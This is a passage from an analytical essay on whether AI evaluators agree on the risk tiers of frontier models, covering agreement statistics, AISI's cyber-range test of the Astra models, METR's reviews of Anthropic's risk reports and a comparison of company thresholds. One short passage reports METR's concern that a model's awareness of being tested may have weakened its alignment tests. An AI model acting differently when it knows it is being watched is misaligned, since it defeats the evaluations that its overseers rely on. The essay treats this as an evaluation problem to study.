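Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, although a rating of High is closer to Critical than to no serious danger. Weighted kappa accounts for how far apart the ratings are. With linear weights, a one-tier disagreement counts as one step and a two-tier disagreement as two. A and B were 10 steps apart in total, compared with about 28.6 expected by chance, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 10 ÷ 28.6, or 0.65. Squaring the steps, another common choice, raises weighted kappa to 0.74.

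Choosing the weights for a weighted kappa requires an assumption about how far apart the tiers are. Linear weights treat the step from below High to High as equal to the step from High to Critical, but no company has shown that these steps are equal. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa for risk tiers should therefore also report the weights and the unweighted kappa.

A single statistic, such as the overall agreement of 80%, can also hide where the disagreements are. At least one evaluator chose "below High" in 37 cases, and both did in 30 of them. At least one chose Critical in only five cases, and both did in two. A and B therefore agree least about Critical, which is the most important tier.

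Fifty cases are also too few to estimate this kappa precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.81, which ranges from fairly poor to very good agreement.

### When nearly every case gets the same label

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Suppose A and B agree that 46 of 50 cases are below High, and each rates a different two of the remaining four High. They agree on 92% of cases, more than before, but chance agreement is now 92.3%, so kappa falls to about −0.04.

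That result makes more sense given that A and B agreed only on cases they both put in the common category. They never agreed that a model was High, so if the rating is meant to find dangerous models, neither confirmed any of the other's findings.

But kappa can also change a lot here when only a few ratings change. If A and B had agreed on one High model and each had chosen a different second one, kappa would have been 0.48. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is much less sensitive to rare labels. For the original ratings, it is 0.91. A company could therefore describe the same 50 pairs of ratings as showing excellent agreement or no agreement beyond chance, depending on the statistic it chose. Publishing the full table would let readers see why the two statistics differ.

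Kappa in its basic form also requires two evaluators who both rate every case. Outside testing of AI models is rarely so tidy, because one group may test only cybersecurity, another only biology, and a company may give a third group access to some models but not others. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows for any number of raters and for missing ratings:

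alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A statistician finds the observed disagreement by comparing every pair of ratings of the same model. Three ratings of a model give three pairs, two ratings give one, and a model with only one rating drops out. The expected disagreement comes from pairing ratings at random from the whole pool. Like weighted kappa, alpha can count larger disagreements more heavily. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

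Rare labels cause the same problem for alpha, which is −0.03 in the lopsided example. Alpha also cannot correct for ratings that are selectively missing. If companies invited outsiders to rate only the models they felt sure about, alpha would measure agreement only on the easy cases.

### A government test of Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) is the closest thing to a second opinion on a Critical rating. It describes how two OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor.

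Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had deliberately left a way in for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one, so the models had to find their own.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed every time, though AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it. AISI also reported that both Astra models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses, doing "original and experimental security research" that it had not seen in its ranges before.

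AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. It cited the threshold's second condition, that a model devises and carries out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. This support is valuable because OpenAI's main evidence had come from exercises it designed and judged itself. Sol's failure strengthens the support, since a test that every model passed could not have distinguished High from Critical.

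However, the test is an imperfect check on the tier, partly because a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI acknowledged that they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. OpenAI's threshold requires an "end-to-end" attack, so a strict reader could object that the models had skipped part of the first step. AISI plans to test attacks with and without the foothold separately in the next version, which should settle the question.

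The Zero Energy network also had no staff to notice an intruder and respond, only automated security controls. Whether such a network is "hardened" depends on how the evaluator reads the word. AISI evidently thought it was hardened enough to support the rating, but another evaluator might require an active security team.

More runs on this network would not resolve either question. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this network above roughly 76%, using the same method as for the small tests earlier. But the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Results on ten different hardened networks would be better evidence about the threshold than another hundred runs on this one.

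AISI also knew OpenAI's rating when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had announced it three months before AISI published. AISI reported that its evidence supported Critical, but checking a known rating is less demanding than choosing between High and Critical blind. People who know a colleague's answer tend to move towards it, and radiologists and exam markers often work separately for that reason.

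None of this makes it likely that Astra belonged in the lower tier. Some features of the test, such as the lack of internet access, made the task harder, and AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". But Astra is a single case in which two parties broadly agreed, which is too little data to calculate an agreement statistic.

### Other outside tests

Irregular, the security company that had already tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, and 63% of its Easy ones, compared with 14%. Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. But neither model solved any Elite challenges.

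AISI and Irregular therefore agree that Astra is far better than Sol, but they could still disagree about Astra's tier. An evaluator who treats Zero Energy as a hardened target would probably choose Critical, while one who reserves "hardened" for targets like Irregular's Elite challenges might choose High. Both could accept the same test results, because they would disagree only about how to interpret the threshold's wording.

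Evaluators can also disagree because they make too few attempts. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier range, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of never seeing it succeed. Two such evaluators would have had a 45% chance of disagreeing about whether the model could finish the range. With ten attempts each, the chance of disagreement drops to about 5%.

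The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. AISI gave both models the same tests, so the result is a useful comparison of their abilities. But it can't be used to compare tiers, because AISI published no tier for either model and Anthropic has no cyber threshold for the result to confirm or contradict.

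METR used a similar design for misalignment, with one evaluator assessing several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare because it removes differences between evaluators, but it doesn't test whether another evaluator would have reached METR's conclusions.

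### METR's second opinions on Anthropic

The closest outside reviewers have come to rerating a model is METR's work on Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, often with access to non-public evidence, and considered whether it would reach the same conclusion.

METR accepted the "very low" rating in Anthropic's February 2026 report for the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone.

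METR had a different complaint about another report on the same model, Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk. In its March review, METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Evaluators can assign the same rating even when one of them doubts that the evidence could have exposed a problem.

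The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was published in November and covered Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed about whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends largely on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public version of the August report with what METR disclosed about the private one. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered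 a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

A difference of 0.03 is almost certainly smaller than the error in such an estimate. If the standard error were 0.2, for example, and the errors followed a bell curve centred on 1.97, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Two careful evaluators with the same evidence could easily land on opposite sides of the threshold. Here the two parties seem to have been close on the number, but they disagreed about whether "not yet" described it fairly. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

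METR's reviews also show that evaluators can agree about risk while disagreeing about a threshold. Anthropic and METR both called the risk low in August. Comparing only their risk labels would show agreement, but comparing only their threshold judgments would show at least partial disagreement. Researchers studying agreement would have to decide in advance which judgment to compare.

### How independent the outsiders are

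A third evaluator could not easily check who was right about the threshold, because most of the important evidence is not public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern that the material could help other developers move faster. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Independent readings are especially useful for evidence this ambiguous, but its sensitivity makes it hard to share.

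The terms of outside reviews vary. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they described their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. However, because the reviewers had only the company's own account, they could check its logic more easily than its facts.

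In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, so they should not, for example, hold equity in the company.

Closer access should make outside ratings better informed, though it could make them less independent in the statistical sense. Evaluators who read the company's draft, talk to its researchers and use its measurements will share some of its mistakes. If Anthropic and METR both relied on an indicator that exaggerated progress, they would agree and both be wrong. Agreement is much more persuasive when the outside evaluator has gathered some of its own evidence, as METR had for Opus 4.6.

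### Grades for the frameworks themselves

Several organisations publish grades for AI companies' safety policies or conduct, but none of them checks whether a particular model's risk tier should be High or Critical.

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

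Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so evaluators might disagree about which tier applies.

SaferAI's scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between "partially" addressing a criterion, which scores 25%, and "moderately" addressing it, which scores 50%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one across that boundary would change a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points, and three such changes would be enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

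The scoring process leaves no way to measure how often independent scorers would disagree. One researcher made the initial scores for three of the four parts, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This is a sensible way to produce careful scores, but the reviewers had seen the original scores, so their final agreement is not evidence that they would have agreed independently. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, which would let another group score the same frameworks from scratch.

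The published figures have also changed. An earlier version of the paper gave a top score of 35% and estimated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 52%. The later version gives the second figure as 54% in its summary and 51% in its results. The difference comes entirely from one part of the assessment, risk analysis, where the best combined score is 39% in one place and 28% in the other. OpenAI also scored 28% on that part, so someone may have entered the best company's score by mistake. These changes are small, but larger than the one-point gaps between some companies in the ranking.

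The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. It collects evidence on 33 indicators in six areas and asks a panel of outside experts to give each company letter grades, which it averages. In the summer 2025 edition, Google DeepMind received a C− and Meta a D. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher, at 21%, than Google DeepMind, at 20%. On a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

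Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each group graded. SaferAI scored only the written commitments in the frameworks, and Meta's had more detail on threats and on monitoring after release. The other two groups also counted work such as safety research and published model reports. All three could be right, so their disagreement does not show that any of them is unreliable.

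### Software flaws

Security specialists already use tiers called High and Critical in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight basic questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether a victim has to do anything, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

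The formula always gives the same score for the same answers, but analysts sometimes answer its questions differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use the system and found that they answered certain questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings from before.

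That last figure is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. If each person had scored four flaws, for example, a 25% chance of changing each rating could produce it. Even so, these were experienced users rating familiar problems with a published guide, and they still disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

One answer can change the tier. A flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a system over a network, without special access or any action by the victim, scores 9.8. If the analyst decides that the victim would have to click on something, the score falls to 8.8 and the flaw drops from Critical to High. For some flaws the right answer depends on how people use the software, and two analysts may picture different uses.

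Companies could break their AI thresholds into separate questions, as CVSS does for software vulnerabilities, to help outsiders find the source of a disagreement. If one evaluator chose Critical and another chose High, for example, they might find that they disagreed about whether the target was hardened. But experience with CVSS suggests that a formula for combining the answers would not produce agreement unless the questions were clear.

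### Sustainability and credit ratings

Agencies that rate how well companies manage environmental, social and governance matters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six prominent agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell together perfectly.

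To find out why, they sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three sources.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from company ratings | Equivalent for AI tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | One evaluator judges cyber ability by a benchmark, another by an expert exercise |
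| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying, another leaves it out | One evaluator counts a model's ability to avoid detection, another does not |
| Weight | 6% | Two agencies give labour practices different importance | Two evaluators give the same exercise different importance |

The largest share of the disagreement came from agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. If AI evaluators are similar, a shared list of dangers would remove only part of their disagreement, and they would also need common tests. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories. An AI evaluator who already believes a model is dangerous might likewise read ambiguous results as signs of danger.

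Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, agree far more closely. Berg and colleagues used industrial bond ratings that Jewell and Livingston published in 1998. With letter grades converted to numbers, the correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings was above 0.9.

This comparison makes the credit agencies look slightly more consistent than they are. If one agency always rated bonds one grade lower than the other, their ratings would be perfectly correlated but never the same. Bonds also range from very safe to close to default, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve, just as a mix of old and new AI models is easier to rank than a group of similar ones.

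Still, credit agencies have advantages over AI evaluators. They all predict much the same event, work from similar financial accounts, and can compare decades of ratings with the borrowers that later defaulted. If an agency's grades were badly out of line with defaults, investors could eventually find out. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from. They can observe whether a model breaks into a test network, so they may agree more easily about cyber ability than about whether a novice could make a pathogen.

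Evaluators can agree on a tier and all be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the leading credit rating agencies gave their top grade to large numbers of American mortgage-backed securities, many of which later collapsed. The agencies had made similar assumptions about house prices and had similar commercial reasons to be generous. AI evaluators who use the same benchmarks and depend on the same companies for access could make the same kind of mistake.

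### How to measure agreement on tiers

*AgentStripes* (2026) measured something similar for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks. In its proposed scheme, a panel of three judges rates an agent's capabilities on ordered levels and decides whether it passes a safety gate. The study compared 22 pairs of assessments, each pair with two different panels and two different files of evidence. When both panels gave a rating, they chose the same level 84% of the time and were almost never more than one level apart. Alpha was 0.81, just above Krippendorff's threshold for reliable data.

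The decisions based on those ratings were less stable. The safety gate gave different results in 5 of the 22 pairs. The alpha figure also left out a large source of disagreement. In 116 of the 219 ratings that differed, one assessment gave a level and the other left the capability unassessed. For frontier models, the equivalent would be one evaluator concluding that a model has not reached a threshold and another finding the evidence too weak to say.

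When a panel reassessed eight agents using the same evidence file, the safety gate matched every time and 13% of ratings differed, compared with 25% when the file had also changed. Eight cases are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that gathering evidence may cause as much disagreement as interpreting it.

A study of risk tiers could separate disagreement caused by the wording of a threshold from disagreement caused by differences in testing. Several evaluators would first receive identical evidence about a model and submit sealed ratings, each with a probability that the model had crossed the threshold. Disagreement at this stage would point to the threshold's wording. The evaluators would then run their own tests and rate the model again, and any increase in disagreement would point to differences in testing.

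The main obstacle is a shortage of cases. If two evaluators agreed about as often as A and B, estimating kappa to within 0.1 would take roughly 270 cases, and far fewer frontier models exist. Companies could add older models and rate each one in several domains, although ratings of closely related models would not be fully independent. They could also write fictional case files that mix strong, weak and conflicting results close to the threshold. These would contain no trade secrets, so a company could send them to a dozen evaluators at once and publish every answer.

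## Does the same label mean the same thing at different companies?

Two evaluators can agree on what a model can do and still give it different tiers if they use different companies' frameworks. The frameworks cover similar dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that every member covered at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. But thresholds in the same domain can differ in whom the model helps, what it helps them do, the baseline for comparison and how severe the harm would be. The comparisons below use Meta's policy of February 2025 and xAI's of August 2025, which are older than the other three companies' current rules.

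### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | The tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat from start to finish | None stated | The same |
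| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon, then using it | None stated | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Google, Critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |
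| Meta, High and Critical | Anyone carrying out one of Meta's threat scenarios | Significant help (High), or help that makes the scenario possible (Critical) | For Critical, whatever other tools exist | Catastrophic |
| xAI, release condition | Anyone who asks | Answers to restricted queries | None | Not part of the condition |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are nearly the same, and Google's is close to both. A model that could guide a science graduate through making and releasing a deadly known pathogen would probably cross all three. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both applied stricter safeguards to a model, within about two months of each other, because each company could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold.

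The three thresholds differ in less typical cases. A model that could help a novice make a toxin but not spread it could qualify for OpenAI's High tier, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with using the weapon. Google defines the people being helped by their resources, not their training, so a model that helped only poorly funded experts might cross Google's threshold but not the other two. Google's threshold also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI concentrates on biology and chemistry, partly because nobody can fully study how nuclear weapons are developed without classified information.

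The choice of baseline can change how much help a model appears to give. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of completing a task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI of 2023 and 40% with a new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but 25 over the 2023 one.

### Cybersecurity

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Attackers who want to work on a larger scale | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws | Existing bottlenecks | As for weapons |
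| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone who can give the model tools and a broad goal | Attacks through unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | None stated | As for weapons |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | No threshold | – | – | – |
| Google, Critical level | No particular group | High-impact cyberattacks | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |
| Meta, High and Critical | As for weapons | As for weapons | As for weapons | Catastrophic |
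| xAI | No capability threshold | – | – | – |

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do to a computer system, while Google's threshold describes how much harm would follow. Converting one into the other requires predicting what attackers and defenders will do. A model that automated attacks on moderately protected businesses would be rated High at OpenAI, but it might not reach Google's threshold if defenders used similar models to fix flaws before anyone could do severe damage. Google cites automated defence as one reason it doesn't recommend its stricter security levels for cybersecurity.

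The gap in Anthropic's row exists only in its voluntary policy. To comply with California's law, Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, whose tiers cover cyberattacks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test for offensive cyber abilities and show how they had reduced the risk. Someone who compared only the voluntary policies could wrongly conclude that Anthropic was unconcerned about cyberattacks.

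### Automated AI research

| Threshold | Whose work changes | What the model does | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher's | Has the effect of a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | 2024 | As for weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical | The whole company's | Fully automates research, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | 2024 | As for weapons |
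| Anthropic | The whole company's | Could replace all research scientists and engineers, or plausibly causes AI progress to double in speed | For speed, the expected pace without AI's help and the fastest past pace | Threats to international security or the balance of power |
| Google, acceleration | AI developers' | Has made progress substantially faster | Historical rates | "Severe scale" |
| Google, automation | Any Google team that improves AI | Could fully automate the team's work | The cost of the existing team | "Severe scale" |
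| Meta and xAI | No capability threshold | – | – | – |

Anthropic's speed test, a doubling of the rate of progress, probably falls between OpenAI's two tiers. OpenAI's High tier is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable assistant. That would roughly double the research workforce, but Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a model could reach the High tier and remain well short of Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical tier is far above that threshold because it requires progress at five times the 2024 speed. Google's "substantially" could mean almost any point in this range.

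Anthropic's and Google's tests for full automation differ in the cost they allow and the staff they cover. Suppose models could do the work of a $10 million research team for $30 million. That is within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost, but hardly "approximately comparable" to the human cost, as Google requires. But Anthropic's test covers its entire research staff, whereas Google's covers "any team", which could mean one team or every team. An assessor who took it to mean one team could find that a model had crossed Google's threshold long before it could replace Anthropic's whole staff.

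### What "Critical" means

OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two tiers, while Google uses the word in the name of every capability level except the newer Tracked levels. A Google model at a "Critical" level in cybersecurity might therefore be no more dangerous than an OpenAI model rated "High".

Meta used "Critical" differently again, for models whose risk it could not mitigate, and it promised to stop developing them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it two days later because it judged the safeguards adequate. If Meta had made the same judgement, its rules would have kept Astra out of the Critical tier, and it could have released the model as Moderate. The two companies could therefore agree about Astra's abilities and safeguards and still give it labels at opposite ends of their scales.

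The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold, which explains the mismatch. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks the point at which a company may continue once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's and Google's tiers are the first kind, xAI's limit on restricted answers is the second, and Meta's tiers mixed the two.

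### Severity and moving baselines

Companies also lack a common measure of severity. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard numerical definition, and gave tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage. OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Britain's National Risk Register, which the forum cites for comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 1,500 people would be catastrophic by the British definition but far smaller than COVID-19, the benchmark Anthropic uses for new weapons.

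The forum also describes a disagreement over whether a company should compare its model with a fixed point in the past or with what other developers have already released. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows "risk creep". If each new model added 5% to the risk from the models before it, each increase would look small, but the risk would more than double after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

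Most of the thresholds above that state a baseline use a fixed one, but companies also use moving baselines when they decide what safeguards to require. For example, Google may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level with weaker protection. To do this, it has to rate the other company's model on Google's scale.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on similar comparisons. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall risk reduction or delay its own models until it can. It defines "highly capable" by its own automated-research threshold, which no competitor uses for its published ratings. So the companies already need to convert between scales, but they have no agreed method for doing so.

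### Ratings from 2026

The published ratings of models from the same period are difficult to line up.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, February models | GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as High | Claude Opus 4.6: no tier in the voluntary policy | Gemini 3.1 Pro: past the alert threshold, below the Critical level |
| Cybersecurity, models that AISI found about equal | GPT-5.5: below Critical | Claude Mythos Preview: no tier in the voluntary policy | – |
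| Automated research, summer and early autumn | Astra: below High | Models of mid-July: below the threshold, with progress at almost twice its earlier speed | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex may have received a higher rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was better at cyberattacks, or because Google's threshold is harder to reach. The companies also handle uncertainty differently. OpenAI has put models in a higher tier when it could not rule that tier out, but an alert at Google does not change a model's level. If both companies thought there was a 30% chance that a model had passed the same threshold, OpenAI might call it High while Google reported only an alert.

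GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview are easier to compare because they did about equally well on AISI's shared tests, so any large difference in their labels must come mainly from the companies' scales. OpenAI had a tier for GPT-5.5 somewhere below Critical, since Astra was the first model it rated Critical, but Anthropic's voluntary policy had no tier for an equally capable model.

The research ratings are the most puzzling. If AI tools had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress by July, its models had probably already passed something like OpenAI's High threshold. Yet OpenAI placed Astra below High in September. Anthropic's models may have been better at research, or some of the company's acceleration may have come from extra staff and computing power. The evidence also differed. Anthropic estimated the overall pace of progress, while OpenAI's most realistic test used 41 past research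 problems. How much each factor contributed to the difference in ratings cannot be determined from the published ratings.

### Separating the model from the scale

Risk labels are hard to compare across companies because each company usually rates only its own models on its own scale. If company A rates its model High and company B rates its own model below High, A's model may be more dangerous, or A may have a lower threshold for High. The two labels fit both explanations equally well, so statisticians would call the explanations confounded.

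If company A rates its own model High and company B rates its own below High, rating each other's models would help them determine whether their scales or their models differ. If B rated A's model below High, the scales would differ, because the same model would have two ratings. If A rated B's model below High, the models would differ by A's standard. Both could be true, and a company would need to rate several models to learn which difference was larger.

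A shared test can provide some of the same information without asking companies to rate their rivals. For example, Sol, which OpenAI rated High, solved 15% of Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware, and Astra, rated Critical, solved 38%. If scores on this test closely tracked OpenAI's ratings, its Critical tier would begin somewhere between those two scores. If a Google model then scored 45% but remained below Google's cyber threshold, that would suggest Google's threshold was higher than OpenAI's threshold for Critical.

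This conversion would still be rough, because OpenAI did not base Astra's rating on that score alone, and a model might do well on Irregular's challenges but badly at planning a whole attack. The companies would also have to try equally hard to elicit their models' capabilities in testing, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies it compared, and xAI's was not one of the seven.

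### What the law requires

Laws have made tiers more common but not uniform. The EU code of practice requires tiers but lets companies write much of the wording. METR's sample framework, written for companies to adapt, has an "unacceptable" cyber tier for models that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a certain sophistication, but METR notes that the code does not prescribe this language. A later sample from METR (2025) also defines tiers by capability and attaches safeguards to them. Two companies could both comply with the code and still start their top cyber tiers at very different levels of capability.

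California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also lets developers set their own thresholds. Its legal definition of catastrophic risk gives companies a common minimum for severity, but not a common set of tiers. Anthropic supported the law partly because it preserved flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That may help explain why regulation has let companies define so much of the scale.

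The laws have also led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. Anyone comparing two companies' ratings therefore has to check which document each rating comes from.

### Proposals for a common scale

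The Frontier Model Forum has focused on common concepts and methods, and has not proposed that its members all adopt the same tiers. Its members are working on standard ways to assess capabilities, and it suggests that harmonised practices might help settle the argument over baselines.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on discussions that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They aimed to lay the groundwork for a "gold standard". They would define tiers by expected harm (its likelihood and severity) instead of by capability alone. The number of tiers and the lines between them would depend on how much risk society was willing to accept.

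In one illustration, an 85% chance of relatively minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. A single tier could then cover very different dangers. Under the proposal, companies would build tiers from a core set of harmful scenarios where numerical estimates would be too uncertain. If scenarios did not work either, they would fall back on capability tiers, which most companies use now.

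Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was a good place to start quantifying risk because the field has established methods and incident-reporting systems, and small AI-assisted attacks would probably appear before very large ones. But to calculate expected harm, a company needs to know how many people might misuse its model, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves, as well as how the model performs in tests. The memo suggests that public bodies such as AI security institutes could supply some of this information. If each company made its own assumptions, companies with identical tier boundaries could still assign different ratings.

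OpenAI has also called for more coordination. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), it asked for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, it offered a starting point for shared standards. It has separately urged governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company wanted AI developers to agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up in capability. Developers would first have to agree on what counted as a step.

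### One scale or several?

The best argument for a common scale is that the public faces the combined risk from every company. A government cannot add up the danger from one model rated High, another at a Critical Capability Level and a third that has passed an honesty test. It also cannot easily tell whether a company got a low rating by building a safer model or by choosing a looser definition. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

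But a common scale could spread one company's mistakes to the whole industry. If every developer had adopted Anthropic's original self-replication threshold, which the company later judged too low, they would all have had to correct the same error, probably through a slower process. OpenAI's thresholds may not last either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.

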